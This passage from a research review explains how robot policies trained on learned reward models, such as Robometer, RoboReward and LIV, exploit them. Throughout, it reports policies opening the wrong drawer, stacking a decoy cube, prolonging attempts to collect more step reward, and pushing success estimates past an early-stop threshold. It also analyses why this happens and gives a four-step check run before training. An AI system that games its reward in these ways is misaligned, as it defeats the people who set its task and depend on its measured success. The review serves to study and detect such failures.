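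*DenseReward* (2026) scales its learned score according to the maximum length of an attempt, so that the accumulated score stays comparable to the success reward. Without such scaling, a score of up to 1 at each of 300 steps can add up to 300 and far outweigh a success reward of 1. Even with scaling, the reward can encourage parking. Suppose the puck robot receives its score divided by 300 at every step, and success earns 1 and ends the attempt. Hovering from step 10 onwards earns 0.88, a push that succeeds at step 150 earns 1.15, and a failed push earns 0.30. Pushing then earns more on average than hovering only if more than 68 percent of pushes succeed. With potential-based shaping and the same success reward, pushing would be better than hovering if it had any chance of success.

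### When the robot can affect how long an attempt lasts

When step rewards are positive, a robot earns more by prolonging an attempt, which is why Edwards and colleagues had to cap the number of steps for their robot face. If success ends the attempt, the robot can even earn less by finishing than by continuing. For example, a puck robot that receives its full score at each step can earn another 54 by keeping the puck where it scores 0.9 for 60 more steps, but only 1 by putting the puck on the mark and ending the attempt.

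Negative step rewards create the opposite incentive. If each step gives a reward of -1 and a successful push takes 200 steps, the total reward for the push is -200. If the attempt also ends when the puck falls off the table, knocking it off at step 20 gives a total of only -20. Engineers can avoid this by adding the penalties for the remaining steps after a failure, or by ending attempts early only on success. The second solution requires a reliable way to recognize success.

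*Robometer* (2026) introduces a reward model that supplies this judgement itself. Its training data contain about a million recordings, mostly of robots, including roughly 37,000 clips of people in kitchens. In the paper's reinforcement learning setup, the reward for each step is the model's progress estimate, between 0 and 1, minus 1. When the estimated probability of success passes 0.6, the 1 is no longer subtracted and the attempt ends. Only that last step can have a positive reward, so the robot gains by pushing the success estimate past 0.6 early.

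In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the detector on 4,464 recorded attempts by a simulated arm to open the middle of three drawers. In a wrong-object failure, the arm opened the upper drawer further and did not complete the task.

| Outcome | Attempts | Detector fired | Average step at which it fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2,009 | 73.4% | 295 |
| Wrong-object failure | 1,130 | 89.4% | 236 |
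| Other failure | 1,325 | 1.6% | 297 |

The detector fired more often when the arm opened the wrong drawer than when it opened the right one. It also fired 59 steps sooner, which avoids up to 59 points in step penalties. The recipe gives the success a higher reward in only about one in eight random pairings of a success with a wrong-object failure. Changing the threshold to 0.5 or 0.7 made little difference.

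Early ending is only part of the problem. Even without step costs, Robometer's success probability at the last frame was higher for the success than for the failure in only about one pair in five. In their main experiments, Luo and colleagues gave this probability as a reward once, at the end of each attempt, and policies still learned to open the wrong drawer more often, as did policies trained on the full recipe. The recordings in the table come from experiments that trained policies on Robometer's score, so they may include more high-scoring failures than a policy not trained on that score would produce. In 512 attempts by a policy not yet trained on any learned reward, the average success probability was slightly higher for successes (0.64) than for wrong-object failures (0.61).

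*Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure, which ends an attempt and discards the later frames when a reward model classifies the attempt as successful. It notes that the model needs high precision, meaning few of the attempts it accepts are failures. In the drawer recordings, the detector would have accepted about 2,500 attempts, about 41 percent of them failures. Discarding later frames can create further false positives, because a drawer that rolls shut just after the detector fires still counts as open.

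## Testing a reward before training on it

A robot may practise for thousands of attempts before anyone notices that its reward is flawed. It takes much less time to run the scoring model on recorded video first and check whether the scores make sense. This test is most informative when the videos show the robot's own failures. Videos of people succeeding at the task are the easiest to find, but they reveal the least.

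### Frame order and backward steps

An engineer can test a reward learned from human video by holding some clips out of its training data, scoring every frame in them, and comparing the ranking of the scores with the true order of the frames. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Alakuijala and colleagues hoped to use such figures to choose among versions of HOLD without trying each one on a robot. But the figures they computed on held-out clips of people from Something-Something v2 did not predict how well the simulated arm would learn. HOLD-R had a correlation of 0.67 with a large video network and 0.71 with a smaller network, but the arm learned to push slightly faster with the large one. HOLD-C had a correlation of 0.66 with one network and 0.62 with another, and the arm learned better with the second. Choosing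 by correlation would therefore have selected the worse network both times, though the gaps are small and the HOLD-C network with the higher correlation might have caught up with longer training.

The change from hands to grippers may explain part of this, but frame order is a weak test even without that change. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* points out that any score that rises with time passes, so a reward that measured only elapsed time would get a perfect 1.

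Flora-Rewarder, a recent reward model for robots, scores well on frame order but detects lost progress poorly. *FLORA* (2026) reports frame-order scores of 98.9 and 99.6 out of 100 on two sets of successful robot recordings, and warns that such scores don't establish that the model can detect failures. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* then tested the model on recordings in which real robots also lost progress, for example by dropping an object. The model's score fell at 47 percent of the moments when progress fell, and 83 percent of the falls in its score came when progress had not fallen.

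The count of backward steps that Ma and colleagues used for VIP is a better test in one respect, because it uses footage of a real robot and so checks whether a score learned from human video still works on a robot. But a score that measured only elapsed time would also pass, because it would never step backward. Only the drawer-closing footage included any failures, with 20 failures and 10 successes.

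Their comparison of VIP with a hand-written reward in simulation was a harder test because it used paths that a planner had found by searching for high VIP scores. But the test requires a trustworthy hand-written reward, and an engineer who has one may not need a learned reward for that task.

### Grading labelled attempts

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) introduces RoboRewardBench, a benchmark of 2,831 recordings of real robots with 14 types of body, including failed attempts. Each recording has a human-checked grade from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). A reward model predicts the grade from the recording and the instruction, and the benchmark measures the average size of its error. The paper's own model, RoboReward 8B, did best of the 22 models in the first comparison, with an average error of 0.665 grades.

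This kind of accuracy appears to matter for training. In simulation, Lee and colleagues measured a reward model's error on held-out attempts at several stages of its training, and trained policies on each version. The correlation between accuracy and final policy performance was 0.83. On a real robot arm, policies trained on RoboReward 8B also did better at both tasks than policies trained on Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, whose average error was 0.906.

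This is compatible with the result for HOLD. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the simulated tasks that the policies then practised, whereas Alakuijala and colleagues used videos of people to try to predict a robot's learning. The evidence is also narrower than the correlation suggests. A barely trained reward model is easy to tell from a finished one because they differ in almost every way, and the experiment on the real arm compared only two reward models.

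Many of the benchmark's failures are artificial. About 1,000 of the recordings come from real evaluations of robot policies and include natural successes and failures. The rest come from successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues made failures from these by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial failure if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. Changing the instruction tests whether the model's output depends on it, but the video still doesn't show a robot trying to follow an instruction and making a mistake.

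A model can also have a low average error while giving full marks to some failures. Suppose it grades 100 attempts and gets 90 exactly right. In the other ten, the robot opens the wrong drawer, which deserves a 1, and the model gives the maximum of 5. The average error is only 0.4, well below the best result on the benchmark. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem with RoboReward 8B in *CRITICHACK*. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave a simulated arm's wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.95, the same as the arm's successes.

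*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* addresses some of this with RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots whose failures arose naturally. Its labels mark when the robot achieves part of a task and when it loses that progress. Separate groups of videos show motions that have no effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper, and movements that look correct but involve the wrong object or destination.

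Three of the 27 scoring systems in the study gave the most complete attempt the highest final score at least three quarters of the time, while picking at random succeeded less than half the time. None of the 27 reliably detected lost progress. The general-purpose models often lowered their scores when a robot dropped something, but their scores barely changed when it put the object in the wrong place. RoboReward was among the best at picking out completed attempts but the worst of the specialized models at detecting setbacks. A reward can therefore pass a test of its final scores and still be unsuitable for use at every step.

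Good results on a benchmark may also fail to carry over to a particular robot and task. Robometer scored few of the benchmark's wrong-object and no-effect failures as high as a typical completed attempt, but it had trouble with the wrong drawer in *CRITICHACK*.

### What an average over failures hides

Many researchers measure how well a reward separates successes from failures with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. A reward that scores every success above every failure gets 1, and one that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

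*TOPReward* (2026) is a typical example. On 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts, Robometer reached an AUROC of 0.930. TOPReward, which computes its score from the probabilities that a general vision-language model assigns to words, reached 0.939 with a smaller model and 0.965 with a larger one. Each figure averages over every kind of failure. On RRM-Bench-1K, TOPReward with the smaller model picked the most complete attempt less often than chance. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because *TOPReward* combined several prompts to get its AUROC, but an AUROC above 0.9 on one set of failures is clearly weak evidence that a reward will do well on another.

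Luo and colleagues showed how the average can mislead. Their simulated arm made 512 attempts to open the middle drawer before any training on a learned reward. It succeeded 88 times, opened the upper drawer 72 times, and failed in some other way 352 times. Robometer had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.850 for distinguishing successes from all failures.

Pairing every success with every failure gives 88 × 424 = 37,312 pairs. Only 6,336 of these involve a wrong-object failure. Let $S$, $W$ and $N$ stand for successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, and let $A_{S,W}$ be the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures alone. The overall figure is a weighted average:

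$$A_{\text{all}}=\lambda A_{S,W}+(1-\lambda)A_{S,N},\qquad \lambda=\frac{72}{72+352}\approx 0.17.$$

Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 against the other failures and only 0.539 against wrong-object failures, so

$$0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850.$$

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall figure would still have been 0.76, because most of the initial policy's failures are attempts in which little happens, and those are easy to recognize.

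A second set of drawer experiments started from a different initial policy and included 20,992 attempts by that policy and by policies at various stages of training. The overall figure was 0.813, although wrong-object failures usually outscored successes. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, 13 opened the wrong drawer. Watching the top-scoring attempts would have exposed the problem much faster than the average did.

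Luo and colleagues found the cause by scoring the same recordings with different instructions. When they replaced "open the middle drawer" with "pick up the cup", Robometer's average score for successful attempts dropped from 0.68 to 0.01. When they changed the instruction to ask for the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer scored 0.60. Robometer's scores reflected whether a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the one the instruction named. This test takes very little work because it needs no new attempts.

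### How optimization reweights the robot's attempts

An AUROC near 0.5 is worrying, but whether training will make wrong-object failures more common depends on what an optimizer does with the scores.

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces attempt $\tau$, and let $r(\tau)$ be the total reward for that attempt. Suppose the optimizer tries to raise the average reward without moving too far from the initial policy. It maximizes

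$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of difference that appears in VIPER's derivation. A large $\beta$ makes departures expensive, so optimization is weak. The solution is

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)=\frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{M},\qquad M=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big].$$

Each attempt's new probability is proportional to its initial probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward. Dividing by $M$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

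To see why this is the best choice, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(\tau)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\beta(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)}+\beta\ln M$. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta\ln M-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so no other policy does better.

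Now group the attempts by outcome. If $p_0(c)$ is the initial share of outcome $c$, and $M_c$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the initial attempts with that outcome, then the new share is

$$p_\beta(c)=p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}.$$

When optimization is weak, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1+r/\beta$. Writing $\bar r_c$ for the outcome's mean reward and $\bar r$ for the mean over all attempts gives

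$$p_\beta(c)\approx p_0(c)\left[1+\frac{\bar r_c-\bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

An outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. Whether it scores higher or lower than success doesn't matter.

For the drawer, Robometer's mean score is 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies a mean of about 0.18 for the other failures. The table uses one constant score for each outcome and sets $1/\beta$ to 1.

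| Outcome | Initial share | Mean score | Exponential of score | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 1.90 | 23.2% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 1.84 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.20 | 58.4% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both increase in share, replacing attempts that achieved little. If wrong-object failures had scored 0.20 instead, their share would have fallen to 13.0 percent.

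The same comparison applies as optimization gets stronger, but the overall mean keeps rising. With these constant scores, wrong-object failures become more common until the mean reaches 0.61, when they make up about 37 percent of attempts. After that, successes replace them. Real scores vary within each outcome, so this recovery may never happen. Under strong optimization, the exponential gives the most weight to whichever outcome has the highest individual scores, and in the second set of drawer experiments that was opening the wrong drawer.

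Luo and colleagues also reweighted the 512 initial attempts using their individual scores, with $\beta$ chosen to match the rise in reward that training had produced. For Robometer, this predicted increases of 9.7 percentage points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failure. The measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The predictions were less accurate elsewhere. For one control reward, the predicted gain in success was about twice the measured gain. Because choosing $\beta$ this way requires the result of training, the method can predict only the direction of the change in advance.

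They tested the formula more broadly in a simpler setup, where the policy could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise that lead the arm to behave differently. Over 26 combinations of task, reward and training run, predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failure had a rank correlation of 0.89. Fourteen of the 26 used LIV, a reward that compares an image with a written instruction and learned partly from videos of people in kitchens, so the result isn't limited to rewards trained on robot footage. In the five drawer runs with Robometer, the gap between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the measured change, while the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures correlated at only 0.10.

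### Which attempts compete with each other

The overall mean is the right comparison only if the policy can replace any kind of attempt with a wrong-object failure. In Luo and colleagues' second task, a simulated arm had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a slightly different red cube nearby as a decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Every shift towards one position took stacks away from the other, so more decoy stacks meant fewer target stacks rather than fewer failures to stack anything.

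Robometer tended to give higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the arm had used. When the decoy was in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would become more frequent after training. When the cubes were swapped, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and target stacks 0.73, so they predicted no increase. Both predictions were correct. Comparing decoy stacks with the overall mean of 0.34 would have led them to wrongly predict an increase in the second case.

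In a third arrangement, the decoy was in the favoured position, but its colour alternated between near-red and blue during training. Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target much better than it did the near-red one. Because the policy chose one position for both colours, the clear preference against blue outweighed the mistaken preference for near-red. Luo and colleagues predicted that decoy stacks would not increase, and they were again correct.

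### A four-step check

The reweighting rule leads to a test that an engineer can run before training:

1. Run the initial policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward, exactly as training will use it.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean than the attempts they compete with.

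If the robot will receive rewards during an attempt, the third step should use the attempt's total reward. For Robometer's recipe of step penalties and early stopping, Luo and colleagues scored this total and rescaled it to between 0 and 1.

The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. They applied the check to nine studies, then compared training on the learned reward with training on the true one. All nine predictions held, including seven made beforehand.

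| Task and reward | Wrong-object mean | Mean of competing attempts | Predicted increase | Predicted before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| Drawer, Robometer, second initial policy | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | No |
| Drawer, RoboReward 8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | Yes |
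| Stacking, decoy in favoured position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Stacking, target in favoured position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | Yes |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | Yes |
| Stacking, corrected Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | Yes |

The corrected reward scores images in which the simulator has put the other drawers, or the decoy cube, back where they started.

This is a strong record, especially because it includes settings where nothing went wrong. But the nine studies cover only two simulated tasks and three initial policies, so they are far from nine independent trials. The size of the gap is also a poor predictor of how much training increases a failure. Wrong-object failures scored 0.29 above the mean with Robometer and 0.07 above it with the recipe, yet training increased them by similar amounts. This is probably because the training algorithm rescales its estimates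 of how good each action was, so the original scale of the reward has little effect.

On a real robot, a person has to supply the labels. Luo and colleagues ran the initial drawer policy 120 times on a physical arm and scored the videos with Robometer. The average score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 overall, so the check predicted an increase in wrong-object failures there too. Only ten attempts were wrong-object failures, but the difference in scores was clear. Labellers need a better view than the reward model has, or they may repeat its mistakes, as the evaluators did when a claw hid the gap between itself and the object. In RRM-Bench-1K, more than a third of single camera views didn't show enough to judge the task fully.

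### What the check can miss

Someone must think of a type of failure before they can label it. If Luo and colleagues had recorded only success and failure, the 72 wrong-drawer attempts would have been grouped into 424 failures with a low average score, and the reward would have looked safe. Sorting the failures by score and watching the highest-scoring ones is a sensible way to find categories nobody had considered.

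Rare failures are harder to catch. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 ends in a failure that wrongly receives a perfect reward of 1. A sample of 512 attempts has a 60 percent chance of containing no such failure. But if the other outcomes keep the constant scores from the drawer example and $1/\beta$ is 10, reweighting raises the share of these failed attempts from 0.1 percent to about 11 percent.

The formula also can't predict behaviour that the initial policy never shows, because multiplying a probability of zero by any weight still gives zero. Training can produce such behaviour, since updating a network's parameters changes what the robot does in ways that reweighting old attempts doesn't capture. A robot that has never put its arm between the camera and the puck could pass the check, then learn to block the view during training. Repeating the check on a partly trained policy would catch some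 of these cases, but each repeat would require labelling another few hundred attempts.

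## What happened when agents were trained on these rewards

Researchers can use a check on recorded attempts to predict that training will make a failure more common, but not how much more common. They can find that out by training an agent and measuring its task success without using the learned reward. In such experiments, exploitation is common but far from universal. Training with the same reward model led one robot to stop moving the wrong object and another to open the wrong drawer. The success rate can also rise while an exploit becomes more common.

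### More search in a simulated kitchen

Ma and colleagues kept a reward fixed and strengthened the optimization by letting the optimizer choose from more candidates. The reward came from VIP, which learned only from videos of people. A simulated arm attempted 12 kitchen tasks, such as opening a sliding door, each with three camera angles and three random seeds, for 108 runs in all.

Before each movement, a planner generated 32 sequences of 12 movements, tried them in the simulator, and favoured those whose last image was closest to the goal image. Raising the number of sequences made the planner search more thoroughly for high values of the same reward.

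VIP's success rate rose from about 30 percent with 32 sequences to 44 percent with the largest search. Ma and colleagues ran the same larger searches using distances computed with R3M and with a ResNet, a network trained to classify photographs. Those two often did worse as the search grew, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

A simplified example shows how more search can make a planner do worse. Suppose that 10 percent of sequences make real progress, 1 percent reach a false peak with an even higher score, and the planner always picks the highest-scoring sequence. With 32 sequences, it picks a false peak 28 percent of the time and makes real progress 70 percent of the time. With 320 sequences, and the same reward and share of bad sequences, it picks a false peak 96 percent of the time and makes real progress only 4 percent of the time.

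VIP and R3M both learned from Ego4D, so the choice of footage can't explain VIP's advantage. A third network trained on Ego4D, a masked autoencoder that learned to fill in hidden parts of images, improved with more search but stayed far below VIP. Performance evidently depends a great deal on what the network learned to predict from the footage.

Ma and colleagues also measured how far the arm and the objects were from their positions in the goal image. Planning with VIP reduced both distances across a range of tasks and cameras. With several of the other networks, the arm on average ended up further from its goal position. In HOLD's failures, by contrast, the arm matched its position in the goal image regardless of the puck.

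VIP also worked as a reward for reinforcement learning in the same kitchen, with an overall success rate of 40 percent. A reward given only for true success solved none of the tasks, even when the policy received the exact state of the scene. So a reward learned from human video can make a task learnable when an accurate but sparse reward does not. But the 40 percent is a cumulative maximum. A policy that reached 60 percent and later fell to 10 would still count as 60, so the figure can't show whether further training undid any progress.

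### Learning from recordings alone

VIP's best results on a real robot came when Ma and colleagues used it only to weight the copying of about 20 demonstrations per task. If $R$ is VIP's reward for going from image $o$ to image $o'$, and $a$ is the recorded movement between them, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\tau R(o,o')}\,\ln \pi(a\mid o)\big],$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the reward matters. A movement with $\tau R = 1$ counts 2.7 times as much as one with $\tau R = 0$, and one with $\tau R = -1$ counts about a third as much.

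The robot pushed a bottle into place in five of ten attempts with plain copying and nine of ten with VIP's weights. Its success at putting a toy watermelon on a plate rose from one in ten to six in ten, and the towel task showed a similar gain. R3M's weights helped with the bottle but produced no successes with the watermelon or the towel. VIP's training on human video was also essential. When the researchers trained a VIP embedding on only the robot's own demonstrations, the robot never succeeded, and its safety system stopped almost every attempt.

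A false positive can still make the policy copy a bad recorded movement more often. For three of the four tasks, every recording was a successful demonstration, so the policy had little bad behaviour to copy. Closing a drawer was a harder test of the reward because two thirds of those recordings were failures. On that task, plain copying succeeded in five of ten attempts and weighted copying in all ten.

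Weighted copying is less safe when the recordings contain failures that the reward scores highly. Luo and colleagues used a similar method to prepare the second initial policy for their drawer experiments, with Robometer's scores as the weights. In a test of 32 attempts, this update raised wrong-drawer failures from one to seven. The sample is small, but such failures would likely increase if the recordings included them and Robometer scored them highly.

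### An hour of practice with a reward from first-person video

After 100 practice attempts per task, Verghese and Atkeson's object-motion reward raised a real robot's success at all three tasks, while VIP's reward lowered it. This is the strongest evidence here that a reward learned only from human video can improve a real robot through trial and error. The object-motion reward was learned from clips in Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS, another collection of first-person video.

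The training method limited how far the robot could stray from its demonstrations. The initial policy $\pi_0$ stayed frozen, and reinforcement learning trained a second network, $\pi_c$, to correct it:

$$\pi(s)=\pi_0(s)+\alpha\,\pi_c(s).$$

The constant $\alpha$ limits the size of the corrections. Half the data in each update came from the ten demonstrations, in which the right correction is close to zero. Even with these restraints, VIP's reward led the agent to skip grasping the cloth in one run.

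The size of the improvement is uncertain. Verghese and Atkeson measured each initial policy in only 20 attempts, so a measured success rate of 45 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 25 to 65 percent. The improvement in folding the cloth is the most convincing, because it was large and the three runs gave similar results. The smaller improvement in wiping the counter could be due to chance, especially since performance on that task was sensitive to how people reset the scene between attempts.

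The object-motion reward was exploitable at first. It gave the robot a value between 0 and 1 at every step, and completing the task ended the attempt. During testing, the robot began to delay finishing and kept manipulating the objects to collect more reward.

Verghese and Atkeson subtracted 1 from the reward at every step so that the robot no longer gained by delaying. The better results on the real robot therefore depend on this subtraction as well as on what the reward measured.

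VIP did much less harm in simulation, where training lasted far longer. Verghese and Atkeson suggest that more data helps the robot escape behaviour that earns some reward without finishing the task. Their reporting may also explain part of the difference. The simulation curves show the best version of the policy so far, so they can't fall when the policy gets worse, whereas the real-robot figures come from the final version. On the simulated microwave, they also tried RoboReward, which gives one grade at the end of an attempt. It worked better than a simple success signal but worse than all the rewards that gave guidance at every step.

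### Success and the wrong drawer rise together

Luo and colleagues designed their drawer experiments to distinguish real progress from one exploit. An attempt succeeded if it opened the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if it opened the upper drawer, which was already partly open, more than 20 millimetres further. The simulator supplied these measurements, which the reward models never received.

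The initial policy was a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and refines it into a short series of movements. It was trained on demonstrations, without any learned reward. Reinforcement learning then adjusted all 252 million parameters of the network that does the refining, over 40 rounds of 126 attempts, with the reward given once at the end of each attempt. Control runs used the same method with a ground-truth reward in place of the learned one: how far the middle drawer was open at the end. The researchers tested every policy on the same 512 simulated trials.

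The table shows the changes, in percentage points, from the initial policy's 17.2 percent success and 14.1 percent wrong-object failures.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three learned rewards increased the success rate, but each increased wrong-object failures at least as much. An engineer who watched only the success rate would have considered all three useful. The recipe, with its step penalties and early stopping, was no safer than Robometer's score given once at the end.

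The difference between Robometer and the ground truth is very unlikely to be due to chance. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in the five Robometer runs and changed by −0.4 to +4.1 points in the five ground-truth runs. There are 252 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and only two of them put the five largest increases in the same group. Luo and colleagues then trained three more policies with each reward on another machine, and wrong-object failures still rose more in each of the eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight ground-truth runs.

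Both groups of policies ended up about equally far from the initial policy, so greater change during training doesn't explain why the Robometer policies had more wrong-object failures. Robometer also produced more of these failures than the ground truth with thresholds from 5 to 50 millimetres, so the result doesn't depend on the 20-millimetre threshold.

Even the gain in success includes attempts that opened both drawers, since these count as successes. Over the eight Robometer runs, successes that left the upper drawer alone rose by 4.8 points, and successes that also opened it rose by 5.1. With the ground-truth reward, the increases were 10.8 and 3.7 points. An engineer would presumably want the first kind of success, which Robometer increased by less than half as much as the ground-truth reward did.

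The second initial policy had already trained on learned rewards, including Robometer, and used a different cabinet layout. Further training on Robometer raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8. Training it instead with a ground-truth reward for each increase in the drawer's opening raised success by 13.3 points and reduced wrong-object failures by 1.6.

Luo and colleagues compared the same simulated trials before and after training. Across the five Robometer runs, 302 attempts that had previously achieved little became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. The policy had mostly learned to open a drawer in trials where it had previously achieved little, but it often opened the wrong one.

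Stopping training earlier would have reduced the exploit but also the gain in success. After 10 rounds, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points and success by 1.1 points; after 20, by 2.0 and 3.1; after 30, by 2.7 and 6.2; and after 40, by 3.8 and 8.4.

### The same policies on a physical robot

Luo and colleagues built a full-scale physical copy of the drawer scene and ran the simulation-trained policies on a real arm without further training. They ran the initial policy 120 times and each of the three Robometer and three ground-truth policies 40 times, mixing the conditions in random order.

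The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of trials, the ground-truth policies in 10.0 percent and the Robometer policies in 24.2 percent. The estimated difference between the two trained groups is 14.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer 9 to 11 times in its 40 trials, compared with 3 to 5 times for each ground-truth policy.

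Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and to 20.0 percent with the ground truth. There were too few trials to distinguish 17.5 from 20.0 percent. The trials do show that the wrong-drawer behaviour was not just an artifact of the simulator, although the exploitation happened in simulation, since the real arm did no learning.

### Swapping two cubes

The stacking experiments show how much the outcome can depend on the scene. Luo and colleagues started with a policy that had learned from 48 demonstrations, half stacking the target cube and half stacking the decoy. They then trained it on Robometer's rewards in three arrangements, with at least three runs in each.

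When the near-red decoy was in the position that Robometer favoured, training on Robometer's reward raised the share of attempts in which the arm stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 percent. Training on true success in the same arrangement eliminated decoy stacks. After the researchers swapped the cubes, Robometer training reduced decoy stacks from 18 percent to zero, and task success rose to 88 percent. In the third arrangement, where the decoy's colour alternated, Robometer training also eliminated decoy stacks, and task success rose to 84 percent.

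Robometer would have looked like an excellent reward for stacking if the researchers had tested only the swapped arrangement, where the position it scored higher happened to match the task.

### When success itself falls

Luo and colleagues have so far found that training with Robometer increased both success at the drawer task and use of the exploit. The result was worse in their simpler setup, where the policy only chooses among 24 fixed noise patterns.

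Five drawer runs with Robometer included 224 test attempts in total. Before training, the arm succeeded in 43 of them and opened the wrong drawer in 41. After training on Robometer, it succeeded in 15 and opened the wrong drawer in 187, yet Robometer's average score rose in every run, in one case from 0.30 to 0.79. After training on the ground-truth reward, the arm succeeded in 173, so the noise patterns did allow it to do the task.

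This probably happened because the setup lets an optimizer concentrate on a few high-scoring behaviours. At first the policy chose evenly among the 24 patterns. After training, its choices were about as concentrated as an even choice among three. When optimization is this strong, the reweighting rule favours the highest individual scores, which Robometer gave to opening the wrong drawer.

### LIV and footage of people in kitchens

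Of the rewards Luo and colleagues tested, LIV is the closest to human video, because it learned partly from footage of people in kitchens. It scores only the last image of an attempt. The researchers used it in the same setup with 24 noise patterns.

On the stacking task with a blue decoy, all four LIV runs went badly. The totals below cover 256 test attempts for each policy.

| Policy | Target stacked | Decoy stacked | Average LIV score |
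|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81 | 72 | −0.170 |
| Trained on LIV | 16 | 177 | −0.163 |
| Trained on true success | 226 | 17 | −0.177 |

The LIV score fell when a policy learned to stack the correct cube and rose when it learned to stack the wrong one, so more training with this reward wouldn't have fixed the problem. When Luo and colleagues tested the same LIV-trained policies with the near-red decoy, the number of decoy stacks hardly changed. The policy could see the scene before choosing a noise pattern, so it could behave differently with each colour.

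In four of the six runs on the drawer task, the LIV score clearly rose while success did not, which meets the definition of exploitation. Out of 256 attempts in total, there were 8 fewer successes, 33 fewer wrong-object failures and 41 more failures of other kinds. The policies had learned some way to raise the score without opening either drawer enough to count. Counting only wrong-object failures would miss this, because they did not reliably increase in any of the six runs.

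Across the experiments with noise patterns, Luo and colleagues found a reliable increase in wrong-object failures in 11 of 29 combinations of training run and decoy colour. The 11 included all five drawer runs with Robometer and all four LIV stacking runs with a blue decoy. None of the five Robometer stacking runs showed a reliable increase with a blue decoy, and success rose sharply in those tests. Judging by the LIV drawer runs, 11 of 29 probably understates exploitation in general. The experiments also cover only two tasks, each with an obvious wrong object, so the figure isn't an estimate for robotics as a whole.

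### Successful training with Robometer

*Robometer* reports that the same reward model worked well in real-robot experiments. The robot started with a general policy trained on a large collection of robot recordings, and reinforcement learning changed the noise from which that policy generated its movements. This resembles the setup with 24 patterns, except that the robot wasn't limited to a fixed list.

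The robot had to put a bowl on a table. After about 45 minutes of practice, its success rate had risen from 20 to 85 percent, and it had learned to avoid collisions and to stop moving the wrong object. With RoboReward 4B, a smaller version of the model used in the drawer experiments, its success rate reached only 55 percent. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. In a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on the pot, success rose from 20 to 70 percent with Robometer and stayed at 20 percent with RoboReward.

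Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a rise from 20 to 85 percent is too large to dismiss. The rise is consistent with the drawer results because a bowl looks different from the other objects on a table, while two drawers in a cabinet may differ only in position. Robometer could therefore recognize a bowl even though it failed to follow the word "middle."

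### The studies side by side

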